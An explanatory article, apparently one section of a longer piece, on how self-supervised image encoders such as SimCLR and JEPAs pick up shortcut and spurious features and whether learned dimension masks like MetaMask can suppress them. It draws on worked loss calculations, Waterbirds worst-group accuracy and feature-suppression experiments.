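# Spurious and Confounding Features in Self-Supervised Visual Representations, and Whether Learned Dimension Masks Can Suppress Them

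## What are self-supervised visual representations, and what makes a feature in them spurious?

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. In computer vision, the network is usually an encoder, which takes an image and outputs a vector of numbers called a representation. Later programs use this vector in place of the raw pixels. The training signal comes from the images themselves. For example, the encoder may learn to match two altered copies of the same photograph. Other people then build classifiers or search tools on the trained encoder, often for tasks that its makers never considered.

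Such encoders are now standard. In *Position*, Lao (2026) reviewed the 287 papers with "unsupervised" in their titles at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, between 2020 and 2025. A growing share of them relied on an outside pre-trained model, and a few families, including DINO, CLIP and MoCo, accounted for much of that use. A flaw in one popular encoder therefore reaches many systems.

A feature is a property of an image that a representation may or may not record. A core feature determines the label for a given task, while a spurious feature is correlated with the label in a given dataset but does not determine it. In a picture of a mallard in front of a bamboo forest, the bill and plumage are core features because they make the bird a waterbird. The forest is a spurious feature. Most birds in front of forests are landbirds, so a classifier that relies on the forest will mislabel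 the mallard as one.

### Training an encoder without labels

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a convenient model of the process. SimCLR first makes two views of the mallard picture by applying random alterations, called augmentations. For each view, it enlarges a random crop to full size, randomly distorts the colours and adds some blur. One view might show the head and a few bamboo stems, and the other most of the body with its greens turned brown. The two views form a positive pair, which the encoder should represent alike.

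The encoder *f* turns each view into a representation *h*. With ResNet-50, a widely used image network, *h* has 2,048 coordinates, or dimensions. A small second network, the projector *g*, then maps *h* to a shorter vector *z* with 128 dimensions, and the training loss applies to *z*. A batch of *N* images yields 2*N* views. For a positive pair *i* and *j* the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]}\, \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

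The function sim is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which ranges from −1 to 1. The index *k* runs over all the views in the batch. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]}$ is 0 when *k* = *i* and 1 otherwise, so the sum leaves out the comparison of a view with itself. The temperature τ is a positive constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The 2(*N* − 1) views from other images serve as negatives, and the total loss covers every positive pair in both orders. Chen and colleagues call this version NT-Xent, and losses of this form are generally called InfoNCE.

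Suppose a batch contains two images, a mallard and a gull, with two views of each. The first mallard view has similarity 0.8 with the other mallard view, and 0.3 and 0.1 with the gull views. With τ = 0.5, the three exponentials are about 4.95, 1.82 and 1.22, so the fraction is 0.62 and the loss is 0.48. With the same similarities, lowering τ to 0.1 reduces the loss to below 0.01. Real batches are much larger. SimCLR's default of 4,096 images gives each positive pair 8,190 negatives.

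Nothing in the formula refers to birds. The loss falls whenever the two mallard views become more alike relative to the other views, and bamboo stems visible in both crops can bring that about as well as a bill can. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, put the point in terms of mutual information, the amount that one view reveals about the other. If *K* is the number of candidates in the denominator, then

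$$I(v_1; v_2) \geq \log K - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCE}}$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two views and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCE}}$ is the average loss. Lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the shared information, whatever that information happens to be about.

After training, Chen and colleagues discard the projector *g* and keep *h*. Although the loss is applied to *z*, linear classifiers did better on *h* by more than 10%. They conjecture that the loss trains *z* to ignore the augmentations, so *g* removes information that *h* still holds. Their own test supports this. They added rotation to the augmentations and trained small networks to tell which of four rotations a picture had undergone. The networks scored 67.6% from *h* and 25.6% from *z*, where guessing gives 25%. The representation that later tasks receive therefore contains a good deal more than the training loss rewards.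 This helps if a later task needs orientation or colour, but it can hurt if the extra content is a spurious feature such as bamboo.

Contrastive learning is one of several families of self-supervised methods. Redundancy-reduction methods, such as Barlow Twins, use no negatives. They train each dimension of *z* to agree across the two views while staying uncorrelated with the other dimensions. DINO uses self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network on other views of the same image. The teacher is a slowly moving average of the student. SimSiam, a related method that appears in several experiments on spurious features, also matches two views without negatives but has no averaged teacher. Image-masking methods, such as masked autoencoders, hide patches of the image and train the network to fill them in.

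Dimension masks are unrelated to image masking, which hides parts of the input, such as the mallard's head in one picture and a patch of forest in the next. A dimension mask multiplies each dimension of the representation by a weight. If the representation *h* is (0.9, 0.2, 1.4) and the mask is (1, 0, 0.5), the masked representation is (0.9, 0, 0.7). This mask sets the second dimension to zero for every image. *MetaMask* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2022) learns a mask of this kind while training the encoder.

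### Measuring what a representation contains

The quality of a representation is usually measured with a linear probe. Researchers freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its representations of labelled images, and measure the classifier's accuracy on new images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, SimCLR reached a linear-probe accuracy of 69.3% with a standard ResNet-50 and 76.5% with a network four times as wide. Nearest-neighbour evaluation instead labels a new image using the labels of the training images whose representations are closest, without training a classifier. Li and colleagues use nearest neighbours for CIFAR-10, a small ten-category dataset, and a linear probe for ImageNet.

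A linear probe can learn a weight near zero for a useless dimension, whereas nearest-neighbour evaluation includes every dimension in the distance at the scale the encoder gave it. A mask may therefore improve nearest-neighbour accuracy simply by removing dimensions that a probe would have given little weight anyway.

Both tests normally report an average over all test images, and an average can hide complete failure on a small group of images. Suppose 1,000 test images include 475 waterbirds on water, 475 landbirds on land, 25 waterbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water. A classifier that uses only the background gets the first 950 right and the other 50 wrong. Its average accuracy is 95%, but its accuracy on waterbirds on land, such as mallards in bamboo forests, is zero.

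Worst-group accuracy reveals when a classifier relies on a spurious feature. It is the lowest accuracy across groups of test images, with one group for each combination of label and spurious attribute. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Three other datasets with the same structure are common in the literature.

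| Dataset | Label to predict | Spurious attribute | Exceptions to the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 56 of 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men |
| Coloured MNIST | which of two classes a handwritten digit belongs to | colour of the digit | digits in the other class's usual colour |
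| MetaShift | cat or dog | indoor or outdoor background | pets in the other animal's usual setting |

Sagawa and colleagues trained ordinary supervised classifiers on Waterbirds and CelebA. Average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% and 41.1%. The two measures can also change almost independently. When training on Waterbirds stopped after a single pass through the data, average accuracy fell to 93.8% and worst-group accuracy to 6.7%. Training that minimised the worst group's loss, with the same early stop, gave an average accuracy of 93.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 86.0%. The pictures evidently show enough of the bird to classify it, but the ordinary classifiers failed to use that information. All of these networks were trained with labels, so the results establish that the problem is real but do not show whether it affects encoders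 trained without labels.

The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% with that weighting and 50% without it. Averages from different papers are comparable only if the weighting is the same.

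A small gap between average and worst-group accuracy proves little when both are low. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, trained SimSiam encoders from scratch on Waterbirds and fitted linear probes to them on balanced data. In one set of runs, average accuracy was between 50.5% and 52.0% and worst-group accuracy was just above 47%. The gap is under five points, but random guessing between two classes would score 50%, so the probes had hardly learned to distinguish the two kinds of bird.

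### Four things that go by the name of shortcut or confounder

Researchers use "shortcut" and "confounder" loosely, and arguments about whether a method removes them often depend on which meaning the writer intends.

Self-supervised training has no labels to predict, but an encoder can still solve the training task by relying on shortcut features. Two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. An encoder could therefore use colour as a shortcut, pairing the mallard's two views by their greens and browns without representing a bird. Chen and colleagues suspect that networks do exploit this shortcut, which is why they combine cropping with colour distortion.

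A spurious correlation links a learned feature to the label of a later task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious when the feature isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the correlation is perfect. It becomes a shortcut once a model bases its decisions on it. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more time near water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

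In causal modelling, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate although neither causes the other. When the survey applies this definition to the bird example, the confounder is the bird's own anatomy and abilities, because they influence where it lives and also determine whether it counts as a waterbird. A good classifier should use these characteristics, and the background is only another effect of them. The survey therefore recommends keeping "confounder" for the causal meaning and saying "shortcut" otherwise.

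MetaMask defines a "dimensional confounder" differently, as a set of dimensions that hold "harmful" information and so lower the model's performance, such as dimensions that record chaotic background. Li and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "confounder" in its idiomatic sense, not in the sense of structural causal models. Their criterion is therefore the effect on accuracy and doesn't include correlation with a label.

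A dimension can be helpful by the accuracy criterion and still be spurious. Suppose a dimension of *h* responds to bamboo and other land vegetation. On data with the 95-to-5 split of Waterbirds, it may well raise a probe's average accuracy, since the background usually matches the bird, but it also leads the probe to classify the mallard as a landbird. Conversely, a dimension of pure noise can lower nearest-neighbour accuracy without being correlated with any label. A method that suppresses noisy dimensions may leave the bamboo dimension unchanged, so higher average accuracy would not show that spurious dimensions had been suppressed.

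### Spurious for which task?

The survey also covers sorting the same pictures by habitat. The background then becomes the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one, even though the images and the encoder are unchanged.

In self-supervised learning, people choose the downstream tasks after training the encoder. Hamidieh and colleagues define spurious features in unlabelled data as those that correlate strongly with core features in most training examples but are not useful for downstream tasks. This definition is sensible, but applying it requires some idea of what those tasks will be.

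Tian and colleagues made the dependence precise. Let *x* be the image and *y* the label of a later task. Under their assumptions about the encoder, the best views for that task are the solution of

$$\min_{v_1, v_2} I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)$$

In words, each view should keep all the information in the image about the label, and the two views should otherwise share as little as possible. If they share less than this, the encoder loses information that the task needs, and if they share more, it also learns irrelevant information. Because the constraint includes the label *y*, different tasks generally have different ideal views. An ideal pair for naming birds would show the mallard in front of two unrelated backgrounds, while an ideal pair for naming habitats would show two unrelated birds in the same bamboo forest. Tian and colleagues give the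 example of the time of day, which the encoder should ignore for most tasks but must keep if the task is to tell the time of day.

The same conflict arises in practice with microscope images of tissue. Colour may be a nuisance when classifying tumours in slides with the common H&E stain, as *Learning Representations with Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for Histopathology Applications* (2021) points out, but an important feature when scoring immunohistochemical stains. An encoder trained to ignore colour would suit the tumour task but could fail at the other.

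One response is to keep more information. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) argues that contrastive encoders can over-fit to the information their views share, and proposes increasing the mutual information between the representation and the input. This preserves information for tasks that nobody foresaw, but it presumably also keeps more of the bamboo, which leaves later users more to remove.

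In practice, designers decide which features count as spurious when they choose the images and augmentations. Lao argues that these choices are a form of human supervision even without labels, because contrastive learning builds in assumptions about which variations an encoder should ignore, and a photographer who centres an object has already marked it as important. A dimension mask involves the same kind of choice. Setting the bamboo dimension to zero would help a bird classifier with the mallard but hurt a habitat classifier, and a method that learns its mask during unlabelled training makes that choice before anyone has said which classifier will use the encoder.

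## How does the training task let shortcuts into a representation?

Self-supervised training tasks are intended to require an encoder to record what a picture shows, but most also have easier solutions. Once the encoder has found one, its loss is already low, and further training does little to add the missing content.

### Colour fringes, logos and histograms

Before contrastive learning became common, researchers trained networks on pretext tasks, which are puzzles whose answers can be generated from the image itself, without human labels. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut two neighbouring patches from a photograph and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second patch occupied relative to the first. If one patch shows a mallard's bill and the other its breast, anyone who recognises the parts can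 work out the arrangement. The task therefore seemed to require some knowledge of objects.

Doersch and colleagues guarded against some shortcuts in advance. An edge or texture that continues from one patch into the next reveals how the patches are arranged, so they left gaps of about 48 pixels between patches 96 pixels wide. They also shifted each patch randomly by up to seven pixels (jitter), because long lines can cross a gap.

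The network also used a cue from the camera lens. Lenses focus different wavelengths differently, and in some cameras this shrinks the green channel slightly towards the centre of the image, leaving green and magenta fringes around objects. The fringes vary with an object's position in the photograph, so a network that detects them can work out where each patch came from, and therefore the patches' relative position, without recognising the objects in them.

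Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when searches for similar patches returned patches from the same part of other photographs, regardless of what they showed. To check this, they trained a network to predict a patch's coordinates. On the 10% of images where it did best, the root-mean-square error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting the best images lowers the measured error, so the fairer comparison is with images whose fringes they had suppressed, where the error on the best 10% rose to 0.321.

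To suppress the fringes, they took each pixel's colour *c* = (red, green, blue) and subtracted its component along the green–magenta axis *a* = (−1, 2, −1):

$$c' = c - \frac{c \cdot a}{a \cdot a}\, a$$

For pure green, (0, 1, 0), the product *c* · *a* is 2 and *a* · *a* is 6, so the result is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), a grey. Pure magenta also turns grey, while red and blue remain distinct. This fades the colour fringes along with the green of the mallard's head. The alternative keeps one randomly chosen colour channel in each patch and fills the other two with faint noise. The two remedies performed about equally well.

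Other pretext tasks also had shortcuts. In the rotation task, a network sees a picture turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and predicts the angle. A logo or watermark reveals the angle because its text is normally upright. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, measured the effect of such cues by adding them to CIFAR-10 images. A linear classifier on the representation reached 81.8% accuracy when the encoder had trained on clean images, 17.8% when each training image had a small arrow in the corner, and 19.3% when each had an artificial colour fringe. Guessing gives 10%. The arrow covers only a few pixels and leaves the rest of the picture intact, so the encoder failed to learn content that was still visible.

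Minderer and colleagues stress that a network can stop learning once it finds a shortcut. The shortcut may still be useful for a later task. For example, a dog's eyes reveal which way up a picture is, and a dog classifier may well need them.

Contrastive learning doesn't use hand-made puzzles, but a network can still take a shortcut by matching views of the same image by their colour histograms. Chen and colleagues varied the strength of SimCLR's colour distortion in shorter training runs. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.6% at one-eighth of the default strength to 63.2% at full strength, whereas the accuracy of networks trained with labels fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. A supervised network can't use this shortcut, because matching colours doesn't reveal an image's label. The difference fits the histogram explanation, although stronger distortion also makes the matching task harder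 in other ways.

One of SimCLR's shortcuts came from batch normalisation rather than from the images. This common technique rescales a network's internal signals by their mean and variance over a batch. When several processors divide a batch, each normally computes its own mean and variance. Both views of an image are on the same processor, so these local statistics leak information about which candidates could be the match. Chen and colleagues prevented this by pooling the statistics across all processors.

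### What the countermeasures cost

Jitter and greyscale remove information along with the shortcut. Keshav and Delattre (2020), in *Self-supervised visual feature learning with curriculum*, examined this trade-off on STL-10, a small ten-category dataset. They cut each image into four pieces, shuffled them and trained a network to identify the order. Randomly cropping each piece to 95% of its area, their version of jitter, improved a later classifier more than any other alteration. Turning 30% of images grey helped slightly. Using all the alterations together gave a worse classifier than jitter alone. They attribute the harm from such alterations to lost semantic information, which is plausible, but the combined task was also harder to learn, and their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

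The evidence on colour is more direct. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) found that encoders trained with stronger colour distortion produced representations that revealed less about an image's colour histogram and were less accurate on flower and food datasets, where colour matters. In *Planckian Jitter* (2022), removing colour distortion raised accuracy on Flowers-102, a dataset of flower species, by 12.75%. *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that identifying bird species also depends on colour. A male mallard's green head is one of the best clues to its species, but SimCLR's augmentations train the encoder to ignore it.

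Gentler alterations recover some of the loss. *Planckian Jitter* replaces arbitrary colour changes with more realistic ones, which did even better on the flowers than leaving colours alone. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) proposed chroma blurring to deal with lens fringes. This method converts each image into one lightness channel and two colour channels, then blurs only the colour channels. The blurring removes fine fringes but largely preserves a broad patch of green. Such compromises work when the shortcut and the useful feature differ in some measurable way, such as scale. They don't help with the mallard's bamboo forest, which is as large and green as many things a later task might need.

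### When one feature crowds out the rest

A shortcut does harm mainly because the encoder often fails to learn other features once the shortcut satisfies the loss. This failure is called feature suppression. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) tested for it in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* by adding features whose strength they could control.

In one experiment, researchers overlaid handwritten digits on ImageNet photographs. Each photograph received one digit image, repeated at nine fixed positions so that crops would tend to contain it, and they varied the number of different digit images. A digit shared by every photograph cannot help the network match views, but when there are thousands of different digit images, each one almost identifies its photograph. As the number of digit images grew, linear probes on SimCLR's representation became better at reading digits and much worse at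 recognising ImageNet categories. Networks trained on ImageNet labels were hardly affected, so the photographs remained recognisable beneath the digits.

In a second experiment, Chen, Luo and Li placed two digits on a blank canvas, one fixed at 20 by 20 pixels and the other ranging from 20 to 80 pixels across. They then tested linear probes on single digits of each size.

| Accuracy on the digit named (%) | Other digit 20 px | 40 px | 50 px | 60 px | 80 px |
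|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit, trained with labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Small digit, SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| Small digit, SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Growing digit, SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| Small digit, untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

The small digit stayed the same throughout. SimCLR learned it almost perfectly when the other digit was the same size, but at τ = 0.2 learned almost nothing about it when the other digit was three times as wide. In a related test, SimCLR coped well with eight digits of equal size, so having several objects in the picture did not cause the collapse. A lower temperature postponed the collapse but did not prevent it.

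In the third experiment, which removed size as a factor, Chen, Luo and Li added channels to each image's red, green and blue ones and filled each new channel with a single random bit, a 0 or a 1 repeated at every pixel. SimCLR's augmentations altered only the colour channels, so the bits stayed identical across the two views. A few bits sharply reduced probe accuracy on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits made the representation no better than one that ignored the picture. Changing the batch size or the form of the contrastive loss did not prevent this.

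Preliminary runs with BYOL, which uses no negatives, also showed suppression. A variational autoencoder, which learns by compressing and reconstructing images, showed much less of it. Chen, Luo and Li concede that their images are not fully realistic. Few photographs contain a perfectly preserved random number, although a hospital's scanner mark or a photographer's signature can come close.

### How many bits tell a batch apart?

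A short calculation shows why so few bits suffice. Suppose an encoder records only *k* yes-or-no features of each image, such as whether it is greener than average, and both views preserve them. The features have 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible combinations, or codes. If the codes divide SimCLR's default batch of 4,096 images evenly, each code belongs to 4,096/2<sup>*k*</sup> images. Images with the same code receive the same vector *z*. Assume also that vectors for different codes are far enough apart that their terms in the loss are negligible.

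Now consider one view of the mallard. Counting both views of every image, 2<sup>13−*k*</sup> views in the batch have its code, including the view itself. The true partner looks no different from the others, so its share of the sum in the denominator, *p*, is one part in 2<sup>13−*k*</sup> − 1, and the loss is

$$\ell = -\log p = \log\left(2^{13-k} - 1\right)$$

The pull that training exerts towards the partner is proportional to 1 − *p*, which follows from differentiating the contrastive loss.

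| Bits recorded | Images sharing each code | Loss | 1 − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 9.01 | 0.9999 |
| 4 | 256 | 6.24 | 0.998 |
| 8 | 16 | 3.43 | 0.968 |
| 11 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.667 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the early bits lowers the loss by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, whatever the bit describes. With 12 bits, every image has its own code and the loss reaches zero, so recording the mallard's bill as well cannot lower it further. Three colour measurements with 16 levels each would supply the 12 bits if they were independent and evenly spread, so a coarse summary of a picture's colours could be enough. Colour distortion works because it stops the two views from sharing those measurements.

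In practice, images can share a code. If the bits are random, 12 of them leave a 63% chance that another image in the batch has the mallard's code, and lowering that chance to 0.4% takes about 20 bits. The loss also has a floor above zero. At τ = 0.1, it is still about 0.32 when views of different images have similarity 0. This remaining loss depends on how the vectors spread out, not on which features separate them, so reducing it doesn't specifically require encoding the bill.

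A larger batch helps little, because doubling the batch size lets the representation encode only one more bit. Chen, Luo and Li confirmed this pattern by training on images made only of random bits, using only the part of the loss that spreads representations apart. That part of the loss stopped improving after a few bits. They estimate that using 30 bits would take batches of more than a billion images, which is larger than most existing datasets.

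In the calculation, all bits are equally easy to learn. In practice the order of learning matters, because the features learned first leave less loss for later ones to reduce. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, found that a linear probe could read colour well from a network with random weights, so colour has an advantage before training begins.

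### Equal losses, different features

Robinson and colleagues also proved that better optimisation need not solve the problem. With very many negatives, the contrastive loss separates into two terms. One is lowest when the two views of each image have identical representations, and the other is lowest when the representations of different images spread evenly over a sphere. Suppose that colour and shape vary independently and that each alone is rich enough to cover the sphere evenly. An encoder that outputs only colour then minimises both terms, as does one that outputs only shape, even though the colour encoder cannot tell a duck from a bottle of the same colour.

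The richness assumption is strong because a single-bit feature, such as whether a bird is a waterbird, could not cover a sphere by itself. The proof therefore shows that suppression can occur at minimal loss, but not how often training leads to that outcome.

Robinson and colleagues generated images with ten possible colours, ten shapes and ten textures, and trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings. Encoders with lower loss tended to be better at recognising colour and worse at recognising shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs overlaid with digits, those with lower loss tended to recognise digits better and objects worse. In the original SimCLR experiments by Chen and colleagues, lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the encoder's accuracy at picking the correct partner from 87.8% to 90.5%, but reduced linear-probe accuracy from 64.4% to 59.7%.

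One response is to make the matching task harder. A lower temperature gives more weight to negatives that resemble the view in question, and special sampling can fill the batch with such negatives. In tests by Robinson and colleagues, both changes improved how well the encoder represented shape and texture but made colour worse. They explain that a feature shared by the positive and all the negatives cannot help to identify the positive, and every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses it. Comparing the mallard only with other birds in bamboo forests would push the encoder towards the bill and away from the bamboo, while comparing it only with other mallards would do the reverse. Hard negatives therefore change which features are suppressed, and whether this helps depends on what the negatives have in common. Robinson and colleagues then proposed a modified loss intended to avoid this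 trade-off.

If an encoder that suppresses a feature can achieve the same loss as one that keeps it, something other than the loss must determine which one training produces. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, point to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to find simple solutions. They analysed a linear encoder with *p* output dimensions and images made up of *K* features. Two of the features are a class and a subclass. The other *K* − 2 are irrelevant features such as backgrounds, and each image contains one of them. They measured simplicity by the norm, or overall size, of the encoder's weights.

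Their theorem ranks the variances of *K* features, including the class, together with a fixed entry of 1. A feature's variance reflects how well it distinguishes images. Suppose the encoder has *p* dimensions, *p* is no larger than *K*, and the class is not among the *p* largest entries. Some encoders that minimise the loss still record the class, but with high probability the one with the smallest norm does not record it at all. For example, suppose the class (waterbird or landbird) has variance 0.3, the subclass has variance 0.8, and two backgrounds have variances 0.5 and 0.4. The three largest entries are then 1, 0.8 and 0.5, so an encoder with three dimensions has room for the subclass and one background. A fourth dimension makes room for the second background, and a fifth makes room for the class.

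In simulations of this linear model, gradient descent behaved as the theorem predicts. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether gradient descent generally finds the smallest-norm solution. They also trained deep networks on CIFAR-100, a hundred-category counterpart of CIFAR-10, with one random bit added to each image. As they increased the network's width setting from 4 to 128, accuracy on the 100 categories rose from 11.67% to 38.51%. Wider networks usually perform better, so reduced suppression may explain only part of that gain.

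A second theorem describes a case where more dimensions do not help. Nearly every image has an irrelevant feature of its own, and the augmentations disturb the class feature but leave the irrelevant one intact. The smallest-norm encoder then does not represent the class, however many dimensions it has. This resembles the random-bit experiment, where the augmentations never changed the bits. Xue and colleagues conclude that augmentations must disrupt irrelevant features that are easy to learn.

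The theorems also limit what dimension masks can do. If an encoder has completely suppressed a feature, no dimension of *h* carries it, so reweighting the dimensions cannot recover it. Setting the bamboo dimension to zero helps a bird classifier only if other dimensions encode the bird. In the two-digit experiment, a mask could have drawn on information about the small digit at 50 pixels, where probe accuracy on that digit was still 87.5% at τ = 0.2, but almost none was left at 80 pixels.

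### Image masking and joint-embedding prediction

Methods based on image masking can still have easy solutions, although the bit-counting argument doesn't apply to them directly because they don't match views against negatives. *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studied joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA encodes the visible patches of an image, and a second network, the predictor, uses that encoding to predict the representation of the hidden patches. The targets come from a moving average of the encoder, as in DINO, whereas a masked autoencoder predicts pixels.

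Let $x_C$ be the visible patches, *f* the encoder and *t* the target representation. With squared error and the best possible predictor, the loss equals the average variance of *t* that remains once $f(x_C)$ is known, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}[t \mid f(x_C)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}[t \mid x_C]$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty that no encoder can remove. An encoder reaches this minimum if it keeps all the information in the visible patches about the average value of *t*, and the loss requires nothing more. If blending the colours of neighbouring patches predicts *t* almost as well as anything could, an encoder that supports only such blending is nearly optimal. Because the targets come from the encoder itself, they can also become more low-level as it comes to record low-level content, which makes them even easier to predict by blending.

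Xie and Alanwar tested this by changing the shape of the hidden region while keeping the numbers of hidden and visible patches fixed. They trained small JEPAs on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, and repeated the runs with pixels as the target.

| Hidden region | Linear probe, JEPA (%) | Linear probe, pixel target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered patches | 40.8 | 55.1 |
| Strips one patch tall | 40.3 | 52.9 |
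| Twelve small blocks | 49.1 | 59.2 |
| Four blocks | 64.3 | 59.8 |
| Two blocks | 65.3 | 59.1 |
| One block | 62.9 | 58.3 |

The strips are the most informative case because they are continuous and cover the same area as the blocks, but every hidden patch in them lies close to visible ones. Simple smoothing can therefore fill them in fairly well. JEPAs trained with strips did no better than those trained with scattered patches. Mixing scattered and block masks gave further evidence of a shortcut. When a quarter of the masks were scattered and the rest were blocks, accuracy was 5.6 points below the weighted average of the results for each type alone, apparently because the low-level solution competes with the better one.

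To test the role of the moving target, Xie and Alanwar froze the encoder from a successful four-block run and trained new encoders to predict its output. Scattered masks then reached 67.3%, up from 42.1% with a moving target on the same hardware, and four-block masks reached 68.8%, up from 61.2%. The shape of the mask hardly mattered with a frozen target, which cannot drift towards low-level content.

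In video, a model can also take a shortcut by filling a hidden region with content copied from the previous or next frame, so hiding whole frames was the worst choice in Xie and Alanwar's video tests. Hiding too much also lowers accuracy. V-JEPA, an existing video method, hides large blocks, and some of the hidden patches were so far from any visible content that predicting them was close to guesswork. Revealing 100 patches inside those blocks raised accuracy from 36.0% to 48.7%. These results come from small networks, one image dataset and one video dataset, and most settings had only two runs. The explanation also failed when Xie and Alanwar tried it on spectrograms, which are pictures of sound.

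Like contrastive learning, then, JEPAs can reach a low loss without learning the content their designers wanted. It is less clear that they suffer the same feature suppression, because Xie and Alanwar's main experiments vary the mask and do not plant a competing feature. Pixel targets should be more resistant, since knowing an image's random bits does not help a model paint a mallard's missing head. The variational autoencoder's resilience to such bits also suggests this. In the table, results with pixel targets vary much less with the shape of the mask, though the best of them is several points below JEPA's best.

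A training task that resisted feature suppression would still let spurious features into the representation. If a hidden block covers half of a mallard and some of the bamboo forest behind it, the network must predict both, so it learns to represent the bamboo as part of the intended solution.

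## How do image augmentations tie objects to their backgrounds?

Cropping creates a similar tie in methods that match two views. Suppose one crop of the mallard picture shows the bird's head and the other shows only bamboo. The two crops still count as a positive pair, so training pulls the representation of the bamboo towards that of the head.

Such pairs need not be rare. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) note in *Connect, Not Collapse* that aggressive crops can keep as little as 8% of a picture. If the picture and the crop are both square and the bird fills a central square covering 16% of the picture, a randomly placed 8% crop misses the bird completely about 9% of the time. If the bird is in a corner, the crop misses it about 69% of the time. Larger crops miss it less often.

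### The augmentation graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, describe these ties with a graph. Its nodes are all the views that augmentation could produce from any picture. The weight of the edge between views *x* and *x*′ is the probability that a randomly chosen picture yields both of them as a positive pair:

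$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\left[\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar{x})\,\mathcal{A}(x' \mid \bar{x})\right]$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the original picture and $\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar{x})$ is the probability that augmentation turns it into the view *x*. No single picture contains both a mallard's bill and a crow's beak, so no edge joins a crop of the bill to a crop of the beak. But a picture of a mallard on a lake and a picture of a crow above the same lake can both yield a crop of plain water. The bill crop and the beak crop each share an edge with the water crop, so a two-step path connects a waterbird to a landbird.

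The graph covers every picture that could occur, not only those in the training set. In a finite collection, two pictures almost never produce exactly the same view, so a graph of the training set alone would have hardly any edges between pictures. The theory relies on the network producing similar representations for similar crops.

HaoChen and colleagues use the graph to bound the error rate of a linear probe. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is the error rate of the best classifier that uses only a single view, divided by the square of a measure of how well connected each cluster of views is internally. They expect the classifier's error rate to be tiny, because crops of a husky and a cat almost never coincide. Crops that show only background weaken this assumption. If 5% of views miss the bird and both kinds of bird are equally common on each background, the best classifier does no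 better than chance on those views, so its error rate is at least 2.5%. With an internal connectivity of 0.1, the bound is then above 1, which places no limit on the probe's error rate.

### Four groups and four directions

Hamidieh and colleagues applied the graph to spurious features by asking how strongly augmentation connects different groups of images. Spurious connectivity links groups that share the spurious attribute but belong to different classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds on water. Invariant connectivity links groups of the same class with different spurious attributes, such as waterbirds on water and on land. They illustrated the effect with a toy model that treats each of the four groups as a single node. It builds on a model by Shen and colleagues in which the groups were sketches and photographs of clocks and butterflies.

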